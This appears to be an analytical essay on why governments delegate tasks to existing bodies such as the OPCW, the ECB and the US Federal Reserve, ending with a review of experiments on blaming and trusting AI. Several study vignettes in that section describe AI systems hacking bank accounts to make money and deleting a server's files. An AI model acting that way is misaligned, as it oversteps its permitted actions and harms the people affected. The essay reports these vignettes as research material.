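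Arias offered to support national investigations, and said that the Secretariat's participation would give their reports "added legitimacy and credibility". Few officials describe borrowed credibility so openly. A government investigating an attack by its enemy may well have the evidence, but outsiders will suspect it of reaching the conclusion it wanted.

### What the new team found

The Investigation and Identification Team, as Arias called it, began work in June 2019. It has published five reports.

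| Report | Attack | Whom it held responsible |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, March 2017 | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, February 2018 | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma, April 2018 | Syrian air force |
| February 2024 | Marea, September 2015 | Islamic State |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | Syrian air force |

Bashar al-Assad's government called the second report "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. Most member states acted on the findings. Three months after the first report, the OPCW's Executive Council voted 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, to adopt a decision on Syria's possession and use of chemical weapons. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* noted that this could lead members to hold another state accountable for a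 major breach for the first time. In April 2021, the member states suspended Syria's voting rights.

After Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities had good reason to accept findings against him. Table.Media's *OPCW* (2026) reported that they cooperated with the team on its fifth report, the first time Syria had done so. The report concluded that a military helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita, injuring 35 people whom the team could name and affecting dozens more, according to *Syria* (2026), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

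In May 2026 the OPCW disclosed that its staff and the Syrian authorities had found chemical weapons that Assad's government had never declared (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, 2026). Syria regained its voting rights in the OPCW in July (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). By September it had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, in the first such work since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). In October Syria gave the OPCW about 100,000 documents on the old programme, according to the Syrian state news agency (Jeles, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, 2026).

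The discovery supports the OPCW's long-standing doubts about Syria's declaration, doubts that the 2018 decision had stated as fact. It doesn't prove who dropped a particular cylinder, though the documents may help establish that. The new government is also borrowing credibility, since a respected inspectorate can persuade foreigners that Syria has given up its weapons when the government's own assurances might not.

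### Supervising Europe's banks

Euro-area governments chose an existing body in 2012 more hastily and with fewer alternatives. Investors had lost faith in the national authorities that supervised the banks. In May 2012 the Spanish lender Bankia revised its 2011 result from a profit of about €300 million to a loss of about €3 billion. The European Banking Authority, a recently founded EU agency, had also been embarrassed when the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed its stress test in July 2011 and then needed a rescue in October.

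On 29 June 2012 the leaders of the euro countries announced plans for a single bank supervisor involving the European Central Bank (ECB). Once the supervisor was working, the countries' joint rescue fund could put money directly into failing banks. Germany and other creditor countries didn't want to pay for losses that lenient national supervisors had allowed to build up, so they needed a supervisor they trusted.

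The leaders relied on Article 127(6) of the EU treaty. It allows ministers from the member states to give the ECB "specific tasks" in supervising financial firms other than insurers, if they agree unanimously and have consulted the European Parliament and the ECB. EU case law limits the discretion of ordinary agencies, so a new supervisor with similar powers would probably have required a treaty change, which every member state must ratify. Finance ministers agreed on the outline in December 2012 and adopted the law in October 2013. The ECB took over on 4 November 2014.

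Governments in a hurry might have chosen the ECB because Article 127(6) of the treaty named it, which is a simpler explanation than reputation. Expertise explains less, because the ECB had hardly any experience of supervising individual banks. It had to hire hundreds of people, many of them from the national authorities that investors doubted. These supervisors often brought the same skills to an employer with a reputation for ignoring national governments. That is roughly what borrowing credibility would look like, although the ECB also gave them more distance from the banks and politicians of their own countries.

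Three years earlier, an expert group led by Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund, had advised against giving the ECB this job. The group feared that supervision could interfere with monetary policy. It also expected finance ministries to put pressure on the ECB during bank rescues, since taxpayers' money would be at stake.

The 2013 law is meant to limit both dangers. Staff who supervise banks must be organisationally separate from those who work on monetary policy, and report to different superiors. A Supervisory Board drafts the supervisory decisions. A draft takes effect unless the ECB's Governing Council, which sets interest rates, objects within ten working days. The separation can't be complete, because the treaty makes the Governing Council responsible for the ECB's final decisions. The banks pay for their own supervision through fees, so the money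 doesn't come out of the monetary budget.

The ECB also protected itself from being blamed for any bad loans its predecessors had overlooked. Before taking over as supervisor, it examined the accounts of 130 banks and tested how they would cope with a recession. It found that 25 of them had been short of capital at the end of 2013, by €25 billion in total. Mario Draghi, the ECB's president, said the test would be credible only if weak banks failed it.

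### A board that nobody joined

In 2010 the US Congress created a new body, the Independent Payment Advisory Board, for the sensitive task of restraining spending on Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. The board was part of Barack Obama's health reform. The president would appoint its fifteen members with the Senate's approval. If official forecasts showed spending per person growing faster than a target, the board would propose savings. These would take effect unless Congress intervened, normally by passing equal savings of its own.

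Congress could have used an existing body, the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which had advised it on the same subject since 1997. In 2009 Senator Jay Rockefeller proposed turning the commission into an independent agency with power over payments.

No president nominated anyone to the new board. Opponents called it a "death panel", although the law forbade it to ration care. Congress abolished the board in February 2018, before it ever met.

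The board had other problems besides being new. Republicans opposed the whole reform, and doctors and hospitals stood to lose money. Spending also grew slowly enough that the board would have had nothing to propose. If the board had no members, the law passed its duties to the health secretary. IPSA, which was less than a year old when Parliament gave it the job of setting MPs' pay, shows that a young organisation can survive an unpopular task.

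Still, IPSA had staff, offices and an expenses scheme that somebody had to run. The American board had made no decisions that its supporters could cite against its critics. Closing it made no noticeable difference, whereas abolishing the older commission would have deprived Congress of advice it used every year. An existing body therefore has defenders as well as credibility, which matters when its new task is unpopular from the start.

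### Whether controversial tasks use credibility up

A body can lose some credibility each time it makes a controversial decision, as the invented numbers above illustrate. Averaged over guilty and innocent rivals, the neutral investigator accuses 42.5 percent of the time and the biased one 75 percent, so each accusation is weak evidence of bias. If people initially gave an established body a 5 percent chance of being biased, that would rise to 8.5 percent after one accusation and 47 percent after five. Foreigners would then believe its sixth accusation about as much as a new body's first.

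But the body's credibility can also grow. A decision to clear the rival is evidence of neutrality, and in the example one such decision more than makes up for one accusation. The calculation assumes that nobody ever finds out what happened. If later evidence confirms an accusation, the accuser's reputation should improve.

The OPCW's experience after June 2018 offers some evidence that giving an existing body a new task can harm it. States that had opposed the new task of naming culprits then opposed the budget that paid for it, which put money for ordinary inspections at risk too. In October 2018, 27 of the Executive Council's 41 members voted for the draft budget, one short of the required two-thirds. The full membership passed it in November by 99 votes to 27, with 18 abstentions, after defeating three amendments from Russia and Iran. McLeish writes that disputes over Syria placed unprecedented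 stress on the organisation that year.

Critics also attacked the OPCW's older task of establishing whether chemical weapons had been used. In 2019 somebody leaked an internal assessment by an OPCW engineer who doubted that aircraft had dropped the cylinders found in Douma, and Russia cited it as proof of manipulation. Arias dismissed the engineer's conclusions as erroneous. An inquiry published in February 2020 examined breaches of confidentiality, not whether the engineer was right. The dispute concerned the Fact-Finding Mission, which had no power to say who was responsible. But in Douma, asking whether the cylinders had come from aircraft was almost the same as asking who was responsible, because the rebels had no aircraft.

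Some of the trouble came before the new task, when the OPCW only reported facts, so the task can't have caused it. In April 2018, two months before the vote, Dutch intelligence officers stopped Russian military spies who were preparing to hack the OPCW's network. In 2002 the United States had forced out the OPCW's first director-general because, according to Meier, it feared that inspections would undermine its case for war in Iraq.

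Russia's loss of confidence is also a poor measure. Russia had rejected the joint investigation's findings before the OPCW took over, so it had little confidence left to lose. In Thompson's account, the states in the middle matter more, and the votes don't show them turning away. Members suspended Syria's rights in 2021 by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Fewer states voted against than in 2018, and more abstained. In November 2023, members adopted further measures against Syria that built on the 2018 decision and asked the Secretariat to examine new kinds of help for states, according to OPCW (2023). These votes also reflect what governments thought of Syria, but governments that had lost faith in the inspectors would have had an easy reason to vote no.

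The ECB's record is similarly mixed. In 2017 its supervisors published draft guidance on bad loans, and Italian politicians and the European Parliament's lawyers accused them of exceeding their powers. The dispute did no obvious harm to the bank's main task, as professional forecasters still expected long-run inflation of a little under 2 percent, close to its target. In surveys, public trust in the ECB fell sharply during the euro crisis, before it supervised any banks, and partly recovered after it took on the job. Trust seems to have followed the economy much more than the bank's remit. The newspaper study of the euro crisis found that the ECB had already drawn heavy blame for its bond purchases, which makes any separate effect of supervision hard to detect.

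Neither body provides a clean test, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the OPCW had never named a culprit or the ECB had never supervised a bank. The limited evidence suggests that a body given a controversial task loses the cooperation of those it offends fairly quickly, while others wait to see whether its findings hold up. After its first report, the OPCW waited more than four and a half years for a Syrian government that was willing to open the files.

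## Telling the motives apart, and the case of the US Federal Reserve

One new task can serve every motive. Suppose a government gives its central bank the job of limiting how much people may borrow to buy a house. Buyers who can't get a loan will blame the bank rather than ministers. A later government that wants a housing boom before an election will find it harder to start one. Lenders may accept the limit more readily from a body they already trust. The bank's officials also get more staff and a larger say in the economy. The minister who signs the order may have wanted only one of these results, even if all four are welcome.

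Asking ministers about their motives helps little, because a minister who wants to shift blame has reason to cite credibility, which is a more respectable motive. But we would expect a government to act differently depending on its motive.

| Motive | Which tasks move | When | Independence that comes with them | Who asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting blame | Unpopular decisions that somebody has to make | After a scandal or crisis, or before painful choices | Enough that the body visibly decides | Politicians who would otherwise decide |
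| Binding | Promises that are tempting to break | When people doubt a promise | A lot, and hard to take back | A government that needs to be believed |
| Borrowing credibility | Judgements that outsiders wouldn't accept from the government | While the body's reputation is high | Whatever the body already has | A government that wants its conclusion accepted |
| The body's own ambition | Tasks that bring money, staff or influence | When old work is running out or a rival is weak | As much as the body can get | The body |

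Timing does not separate these motives well, because a crisis creates both blame and doubt and also gives ambitious officials an opportunity. It is easy to look up who asked for a new task, but this can be misleading because a body may request a task that governments have already decided to give it, as the OPCW's director-general perhaps did.

A government's behaviour after it delegates can reveal more about its motive. A government that delegated to shift blame can attack the body's decisions in public without overturning them, while one that wanted to bind itself has reason to defend them, because each attack makes people wonder how long the arrangement will last.

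Other explanations complicate the comparison. If governments delegate for expertise, they should hand over technical tasks whether or not those tasks are unpopular. If they delegate because they fear their opponents, they should do so shortly before an election they expect to lose.

### Measuring commitment

Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, tested whether governments grant regulators more independence where they have more trouble being believed. He scored the independence of 33 regulators in seven European countries, covering electricity, telecommunications, financial markets, food safety and medicines. The score combines 21 questions and runs from 0 to 1, as in his later study of 106 regulators. Gilardi gave a zero to the six cases where a ministry still did the regulating.

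He expected more independence in markets that a government had just opened to competition, because private investors would fear that ministers might favour the old state monopoly. He also expected more independence in countries that depend heavily on foreign trade and investment, following Majone's argument that governments can't coerce foreigners.

His other factor was the number of veto players, the parties or institutions that must agree before a policy can change. In theory, having many of them could make governments either more or less likely to grant independence. It makes independence harder to revoke, and so more worth granting, but it also keeps policy fairly stable without independence.

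Regulators of newly opened markets were more independent, but so were economic regulators in general. Gilardi's independence scores average 0.57 for the 21 regulators of electricity, telecommunications and finance, and 0.28 for the 12 in food safety and medicines. Countries with more veto players had less independent regulators, which suggests that stable politics can partly replace an independent agency. Dependence on foreign trade and investment made no difference.

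Gilardi's best model explains about 47 percent of the variation in independence. He also uses it to test how the two main factors, economic regulation and veto players, combine. If veto players are a substitute for independence, economic regulation should raise independence less in countries that have many of them. The result has a positive sign, which means the gap between economic and other regulators is wider in those countries, although Gilardi thinks it confirms the prediction. In Italy, usually governed by coalitions, economic regulators have an average score of 0.70, while food and medicines were left to ministries. In Britain, economic regulators average 0.65 and other regulators 0.56. The link between economic regulation and independence still holds, but the explanation for it is less secure.

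The study also can't rule out blame avoidance, because it doesn't measure how unpopular a regulator's decisions are. Electricity prices annoy voters as well as worrying investors, so either motive could lead a government to delegate control over them. But food scares can also ruin ministers, and governments kept closer control of food safety, which is hard to explain if blame avoidance drives most delegation.

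### Constraints that help a promise

Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of EU legislation, using Majone's distinction between delegating for efficiency and delegating for credibility. To his surprise, constraints in general were more common in delegation for credibility. One might expect few constraints there, since a government that delegates to be believed should leave the body free to keep the promise. But constraints that helped national authorities exercise control were more common in delegation for efficiency.

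Who can use a constraint therefore seems to matter. A duty to publish reasons helps outsiders check whether the body is keeping a promise, but a national veto makes it easier for governments to break the promise. So the table's prediction about independence is too crude if it means only that a body bound by many rules can't be a sign of commitment.

### Eight explanations in France

Elgie, in *Why Do Governments Delegate Authority to Quasi-Autonomous Agencies?*, compared eight explanations using laws, commentaries and parliamentary debates. He studied the 34 independent authorities that France's highest administrative court listed in 2001. They included regulators of the stock exchange and telecommunications, but also bodies for airport noise, phone tapping and doping in sport. Using the court's list kept him from picking only the market regulators that best suit the commitment explanation.

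Elgie asked when governments had created the authorities, what they covered, how they were organised and what reasons commentators gave for them. He then read the National Assembly's debates on a broadcasting regulator in 1988 and an electricity regulator in 1999.

| Explanation | All 34 authorities (four tests) | Broadcasting | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible commitment | Good evidence on three | Limited | Good |
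| Complexity of the subject | Good on two, limited on one | Limited | Limited |
| Copying other countries or following EU rules | Limited on three | Limited | Good |
| Fear of losing office | Good on one, limited on one | Limited | None |
| A leader's personal project | Limited on one | Good | None |
| Wider reform of public administration | Limited on two, mixed on one | None | None |
| National tradition | Evidence against on one | Limited | Limited |
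| Blame shifting | Limited on one | None | None |

Some of these ratings have little evidence behind them. The good evidence that governments feared losing office is that they put political appointees on many boards. The timing of the authorities' creation doesn't support this motive. Of the 31 authorities created since 1958, governments set up six in the year before a scheduled election, about as many as chance would produce when parliaments last five years.

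The broadcasting regulator came largely from François Mitterrand, who promised it in his 1988 presidential campaign and chose its name. In the electricity debate, the minister said that opening the market would not be credible without an independent regulator. But he also insisted that the government keep some of the regulating, and rejected amendments that would have given the new body more power. EU law required the regulator to be separate from the electricity suppliers, but did not require it to be independent of the government.

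The only support for blame shifting came from a commentator, Georges Dupuis, who wrote of the "cowardice of power" and compared politicians to Pontius Pilate but gave no specific evidence. Elgie didn't expect governments to admit to the motive, so he looked for accusations from the opposition and found none in either debate. Their absence is some evidence against blame shifting, because an opposition has good reason to expose a government that is dodging responsibility. But when parliament debates a new body, the body hasn't yet made any unpopular decisions.

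### Why commitment has the better record

Commitment has more statistical support than blame partly because it is easier to test. A researcher can look up whether a country has opened its telephone market or how many parties share power. Nobody keeps a record of how unpopular ministers expected a decision to be, and ministers who delegate to avoid attention are unlikely to supply one. Elgie calls the blame explanation notoriously difficult to test with statistics. An earlier study of why some French bodies are more independent than others, *Credible Commitment, Political Uncertainty or Policy Complexity?* (Elgie and McMenamin, 2005), names three explanations in its title, none of them blame, and concludes that commitment and complexity mattered.

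Gilardi and Elgie also mostly explain how governments design new bodies. An existing body already has most of its independence when it gets another task, so a high independence score can't show why the legislature chose it. Franchino's evidence is more relevant to added tasks, because the European Commission already existed when the EU's legislators gave it new powers.

French parties sometimes avoided the choice by replacing the body. The left created a broadcasting regulator in 1982, the right abolished it and created another in 1986, and the left replaced that one in 1989. A body that legislators have kept for a long time, such as the US Federal Reserve, is more useful for learning why they add tasks.

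### Crisis, blame and reform

Congress created the Federal Reserve, or Fed, in 1913 as the country's central bank. Congress can rewrite the Fed's law by ordinary legislation, and made major changes in 18 of the next 103 years, according to Law & Liberty's *True Manipulators of the Fed Are on Capitol Hill*. Binder and Spindel (2016), in *Independence and accountability*, argue that these changes tend to follow a cycle in which the economy goes into a crisis and members of Congress blame the Fed, then reopen its law. They often demand more openness and restrict some powers, but also tend to add new ones.

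Binder, a political scientist, and Spindel, an investment manager, collected the 879 bills on the Fed's powers, structure and governance that 333 members of Congress introduced between 1947 and 2014. The number of bills rose with unemployment but not with inflation, and it fell sharply when a long period of steady growth began in the mid-1980s. In *The Myth of Independence*, they also found that members introduced more bills in the quarter after the Fed raised interest rates.

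In 2011–12, House Democrats who had won their seats narrowly were more likely than others to sponsor bills on the Fed, and senators who were soon up for election were slightly more likely to do so. House Republicans' interest in the Fed had little to do with how safe their seats were. The blame explanation therefore fits House Democrats better than House Republicans.

In bad years, most of these bills would have restricted the Fed, but the laws Congress passed after crises usually left it more powerful. A member can introduce a bill without expecting it to pass, mainly to show voters that somebody is to blame, so the bills are better evidence of anger than of what Congress wanted the Fed to do.

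### From 1913 to the 1970s

A banking panic in 1907 led to the Fed's creation. Politicians disagreed about whether control should be public or private and how much power to concentrate in Washington. They settled on twelve regional Reserve Banks and a board in the capital. In *Sarah Binder and Mark Spindel on Fed History*, an interview on the Macro Musings podcast, Binder said that no faction had wanted an independent bank, but that they had to accept some independence to get a law passed. None of the motives in the table predicts independence that comes from such a compromise.

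The compromise also won the Fed defenders in Congress. Binder and Spindel found that at least five of the twelve cities got their Reserve Banks partly for political reasons. Dallas, for example, wasn't among the country's fifty largest cities, but it was in the Democratic South and Democrats controlled the choice. Members of Congress from states with Reserve Banks later tended to vote against drastic changes to the system.

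In the Depression, Congress first gave new powers to the president and the Treasury, not the Fed. A 1933 law allowed the president to expand the currency. A 1934 law allowed him to devalue the dollar against gold and gave the Treasury its own fund for trading in currencies. Congress strengthened the Fed's board only in 1935, taking power from the Reserve Banks, which had disagreed over how to respond to the slump.

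Congress blamed the Fed and could choose who received the new powers, but in the laws of 1933 and 1934 it chose the president first. That is a problem for a simple account in which blaming the Fed leads Congress to enlarge it. The 1935 law also has a less cynical explanation than the search for a scapegoat. If lawmakers thought the Fed had failed because its twelve banks couldn't agree, they had good reason to put one board in charge.

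The Fed then kept the government's borrowing costs low through the Second World War and for some years afterwards, as the Treasury wanted. In 1951 Senator Paul Douglas introduced a bill to give the Fed full control of monetary policy. Within days the Treasury accepted an agreement with almost the same wording as the bill. Congress had helped free the Fed from the president, but its members still believed the Fed was under their control.

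High inflation and unemployment in the 1970s brought more blame. In 1977 Congress instructed the Fed to pursue both maximum employment and stable prices, and the next year it let government auditors examine the Fed's work, except monetary policy. Law & Liberty's review says that Congress made the Fed more powerful after every crisis, including this one. But Binder and Spindel themselves, quoted in a review published by the Cato Institute, treat the 1970s as different because Congress mainly imposed a goal and more accountability.

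### The law of 2010

After the 2008 financial crisis, members of both parties were angry that the Fed had lent enormous sums to banks and large companies without saying who received them. By one count that Binder and Spindel cite, the loans came to $1.2 trillion. In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which put the Fed in charge of supervising financial firms whose failure could endanger the whole system. The Act also made the Fed disclose its crisis lending and limited its future lending.

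While the Senate was debating the bill, Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time disclosure of the emergency loans, and senators agreed by 96 votes to 0. David Vitter then proposed letting auditors review monetary policy too, which senators could more easily reject because they had already voted for openness. His proposal failed by 37 votes to 62.

Both votes are consistent with politicians wanting to shift blame. Publishing the loans made the Fed's responsibility easier to see, and refusing the wider audit kept Congress further from interest rate decisions. But the second vote is also consistent with legislators wanting to protect monetary policy from themselves. The pattern of support helps somewhat in choosing between these readings. Binder and Spindel found that Vitter's proposal appealed mainly to more conservative senators and to those at risk of losing their seats, which suggests that a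 threatened politician gains more from attacking the Fed's independence than from defending it.

In September 2014, with interest rates still near zero, the House voted on a similar audit. All but one Republican supported it, and so did 106 Democrats. Democrats who had won narrowly at the previous election were almost 30 percentage points more likely to vote for it than those in safe seats. The bill had little chance of becoming law because the two parties shared control of the government. These Democrats could therefore take a popular position without much risk of changing anything.

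### Why strengthen a body you blame?

Binder and Spindel argue that a stronger Fed makes a better scapegoat. A member of Congress can plausibly blame a recession on a powerful board in Washington, but not on twelve quarrelling regional banks. William McChesney Martin, the Fed's longest-serving chairman, told Congress in 1964 that members were "able to blame us if it goes wrong" and that accepting this was part of the job.

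David Beckworth, who interviewed Binder and Spindel, wondered whether this was too clever for Congress. Binder replied that members are very good at finding people to blame, but she wasn't sure that all of them understood how they depended on the Fed to act. Her answer makes the theory more believable but weaker. The wish to shift blame explains why members give the Fed more power if they plan to use it as a scapegoat. But they may merely blame whoever is powerful, in which case they may have given the Fed more power for other reasons and found it useful as a scapegoat later.

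One such reason is the lack of an alternative. Binder and Spindel concede that Congress may give the Fed more power after a crisis because no other regulator has enough expertise, breadth or prominence. Congress might then strengthen the Fed to help prevent another panic, even if it is angry that the Fed failed to prevent the last one.

Commitment explains less of the Fed's history than the usual theory suggests. Legislators who had deliberately bound themselves wouldn't keep reopening the law, least of all after interest rates had gone up. Binder (2016), in *The Federal Reserve as a “Political” Institution*, argues that the Fed owes its independence to Congress's indifference in good times, not to any theory of how to design a central bank. In the late 1970s, when inflation was high and the Fed should have gained independence according to the theory, Congress instead gave it an employment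 goal and more oversight.

Fed officials don't seem to have thought Congress was bound. Paul Volcker, who raised interest rates to about 20 percent to end the inflation, warned colleagues in 1982 that a mistake would certainly bring legislation the next year. When Ben Bernanke joined the Fed's board in 2002, he wanted the Fed to adopt a numerical inflation target, but it did so only in 2012. In early 2009 Barney Frank, who chaired the House committee responsible for the Fed, told him that a target for inflation alone would suggest that the Fed didn't care about jobs. The threat of new legislation can influence a central bank even if Congress passes nothing, much as in Lohmann's model.

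Borrowed credibility explains the Fed's case least well of the three motives. It predicts that Congress would add tasks while people trusted the Fed, but the biggest additions came just after the Fed's reputation had suffered. The Fed might still have looked more competent than the other regulators, which had also failed, but then Congress would have chosen it more for lack of an alternative than for its good reputation.

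### What the Fed wanted, and what it neglected

The Fed also had interests of its own to protect. In the 1970s its chairman, Arthur Burns, campaigned against the proposed audits, and the Fed's press office tried to place "horror stories" about them in newspapers. Burns got the exemption for monetary policy. In 2010 the chairman of the Senate's banking committee wanted to move bank supervision away from the Reserve Banks. At least four Reserve Bank presidents went to Washington and apparently lobbied to keep it, with support from senators whose states had Reserve Banks.

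In these episodes the Fed was defending its position more than seeking new work, but they still make it harder to believe that it passively accepted whatever Congress decided. The Cato Institute's review notes that Binder and Spindel write almost entirely about monetary policy, while a book by the legal scholar Peter Conti-Brown pays much more attention to the Fed's other functions and to the chairmen and staff who influenced its development. Binder and Spindel also built their account from bills and votes in Congress, which naturally leads to the conclusion that Congress was in charge.

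Consumer protection is one of those other functions, and its history is evidence against both the view that the Fed seeks power and the view that Congress always gives it more. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 had the Fed write rules on what lenders must tell borrowers. In 1994 Congress also told it to prohibit unfair and deceptive mortgage lending, but the Fed didn't issue broad rules under that power until July 2008, after the housing market had collapsed. An agency seeking as much power as possible is unlikely to have waited fourteen years to use this one broadly.

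Dodd-Frank then moved most of the Fed's consumer rule-making to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Congress placed the bureau formally inside the Fed and paid for it out of the Fed's earnings, but gave it its own director and barred the Fed from interfering in its decisions. The law expanded the Fed's role in one area and reduced it in another, although members of Congress blamed the Fed for failures in both.

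The lack of alternatives explains this difference better than blame does. Congress could set up a new body to write rules about mortgages and credit cards because that work didn't require the ability to create money or daily contact with the largest banks. Replacing the Fed as supervisor of those banks would have been harder. Consumer advocates also wanted an agency whose main concern would be borrowers, and the Fed had given them good reason to doubt that it would ever be one.

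The new limits on emergency lending are also hard to explain as blame shifting. Since 2010 the Fed has been able to make emergency loans to firms other than banks only through programmes open to many borrowers, and only with the Treasury secretary's approval. A president who wanted to leave unpopular rescues to the central bank would not have wanted his own Treasury secretary to approve them. Members of Congress may have minded less, because they could then blame the Treasury secretary as well as the Fed.

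### The dispute over the Fed's scope

In 2020, during the pandemic, Congress told the Fed to help lend to large companies, smaller businesses, and state and local governments, without first blaming it for anything. Binder and Spindel think Congress needs the Fed to act quickly in a crisis as well as to take the blame, and here speed is the simpler explanation. Republicans soon forced an end to this lending. Democrats wanted the Fed to pay more attention to climate change and racial inequality, and Republicans blocked one of President Joe Biden's nominees to the Fed over climate.

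Under Donald Trump, the argument turned to whether the Fed should lose tasks and how much protection it should keep. In February 2025 an executive order placed independent agencies under closer White House supervision, exempting the Fed's monetary policy but not its regulation of banks. That July Congress nearly halved the maximum the consumer bureau could draw from the Fed. In August Trump, who had been demanding lower interest rates, announced that he was dismissing Lisa Cook, a member of the Fed's board, over allegations of mortgage fraud that she denied.

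Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, argued that September that other regulators should take over the day-to-day supervision of banks. In January 2026 Trump chose Kevin Warsh, a former member of the Fed's board, to succeed Jerome Powell as chair. Warsh had said in a lecture the previous April that the Fed had largely brought its troubles on itself by straying into subjects such as climate change. This explanation focuses on the agent, the Fed, and leaves out Congress, which assigned the Fed much of its work outside monetary policy.

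The extra tasks may also have made the Fed's independence harder to defend in court. In May 2025 the Supreme Court distinguished the Fed from other agencies, calling it a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" that followed the tradition of the country's first two national banks. The distinction mattered more after June 2026, when members of other independent agencies lost their protection from dismissal. But the comparison with those early banks fits the Fed's monetary work much better than its regulatory work, which resembles what the other agencies do.

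A president who gained control of interest rates would also find it harder to blame the Fed for them. Spindel made a similar point in Trump's first term, shortly before Powell became chair, when he expected Republicans' attacks on the Fed to change once their own appointees ran it. But Trump went on to attack Powell for years, even though he had chosen him.

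## Whether people blame and trust AI systems given public tasks

A government can shift blame to an AI system only if people will blame the system instead of the officials who deployed it, and can borrow credibility from the system only if people trust it more than those officials. People can do one without the other. For example, a patient may trust a diagnostic program more than a doctor and still sue the hospital when the program makes a mistake.

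### Whom people blame when a machine does harm

People are willing to blame a machine. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money without saying how, and the system hacked into bank accounts. Participants blamed the AI more than the user, and thought it had done more to cause the losses and was better able to foresee them. They rated the likelihood of the losses at 16 if the AI had been absent and 38 if the user had been absent. But they judged only the user and the AI, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would have blamed the company that built the system.

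In a November 2026 study, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four stories in which AI had contributed to an accidental harm. In one story, an AI system deleted files from a shared server whose manager had ignored advice to make backups. The jurors divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

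Of the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks in both stories, 69 (36 percent) assigned the AI some fault at least once. Counting each story separately, jurors assigned it fault in 97 of 389 judgements. They did so much more often in the two stories where the company had helped to cause the harm (37 and 40 percent of judgements) than in the two where it hadn't (10 and 16 percent). In these stories, people seem to have blamed the AI along with the company more than in place of it.

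Three jurors who began with identical judgements about a leaked manuscript show what can happen to the AI's share:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One gives the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| One raises everybody's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| One shifts fault away from the company | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

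In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73 percent), at least part of the AI's share ended up with the victim or the user, which Nguyen and colleagues call "blame leakage". Arithmetic explains much of this, since a juror who only wants to keep the remaining parties' relative shares the same has to raise all of them. The victim or the user got more than a proportional share in 26 judgements, which is 27 percent of those the researchers could test this way but only about 7 percent of all judgements.

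A company can thus escape some fault because people first blamed its machine, though this is uncommon. A government would probably gain less. When a public agency runs a system itself, the user is often one of its own employees, so blame that shifts to the user stays inside the government, but it may fall on a clerk instead of a minister. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a human operator who absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure a "moral crumple zone". A government benefits more when blame shifts to victims, because officials can say that a citizen should have checked the letter or corrected the record.

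### Officials who rely on algorithms

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether using an algorithm shields public bodies from blame. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands and found that respondents held public organisations no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by an employee. Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness information*, found that 1,098 Chinese citizens blamed the authorities less for an administrative error if AI had made the decision or helped with it.

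The experiments differ in both country and type of failure. People may think an organisation should prevent discrimination however it makes decisions, and be more forgiving of an ordinary mistake. Neither experiment can separate the effect of the country from that of the failure. The Dutch participants assigned less responsibility when an outside firm had developed the algorithm than when the public body had developed its own, so outsourcing, rather than the use of an algorithm, seems to have protected the public body.

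American evidence gives officials little reason to hope that using an algorithm will reduce the blame they receive. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy ran two experiments on three representative US samples, asking about judges who followed or rejected an algorithm's advice. They expected the advice to change how much people blamed the judge, but found no support for this either way.

A human adviser may be a slightly better scapegoat than a machine. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants divided responsibility between a decision-maker and an adviser, with higher scores meaning more for the adviser. When the decision-maker followed advice to be generous, a human adviser scored 37.5 and an AI adviser 35.0. But participants didn't punish decision-makers any less for following a human than for following a machine. The Zurich experiment found a larger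 gap in the same direction between a person and a die.

Officials may still act as if an algorithm protected them from blame. In Kentucky, the economist Alex Albright found that a lenient recommendation from a risk-scoring algorithm made judges about 50 percent more likely to set lenient bail in borderline cases. She suggests that judges expect part of the blame to fall on the recommendation if the defendant reoffends. But the judges might simply have found the advice persuasive.

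### Asking a machine to cheat

Delegating to a machine can also spare people from blaming themselves. In experiments reported in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one to six cents a roll, depending on the number they reported. Honest reporting would earn about 35 cents on average, while reporting the highest-paying number every time would earn 60.

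When people reported the die rolls themselves, 95 percent were honest. Among those who had to delegate the reporting to a machine, about 75 percent were honest when they specified the number to report for each roll, and about half were when they chose example data to train the machine. About 15 percent were honest when they only turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". This first experiment had 597 participants. A second, with 801 participants who could choose whether to delegate, produced nearly the same figures.

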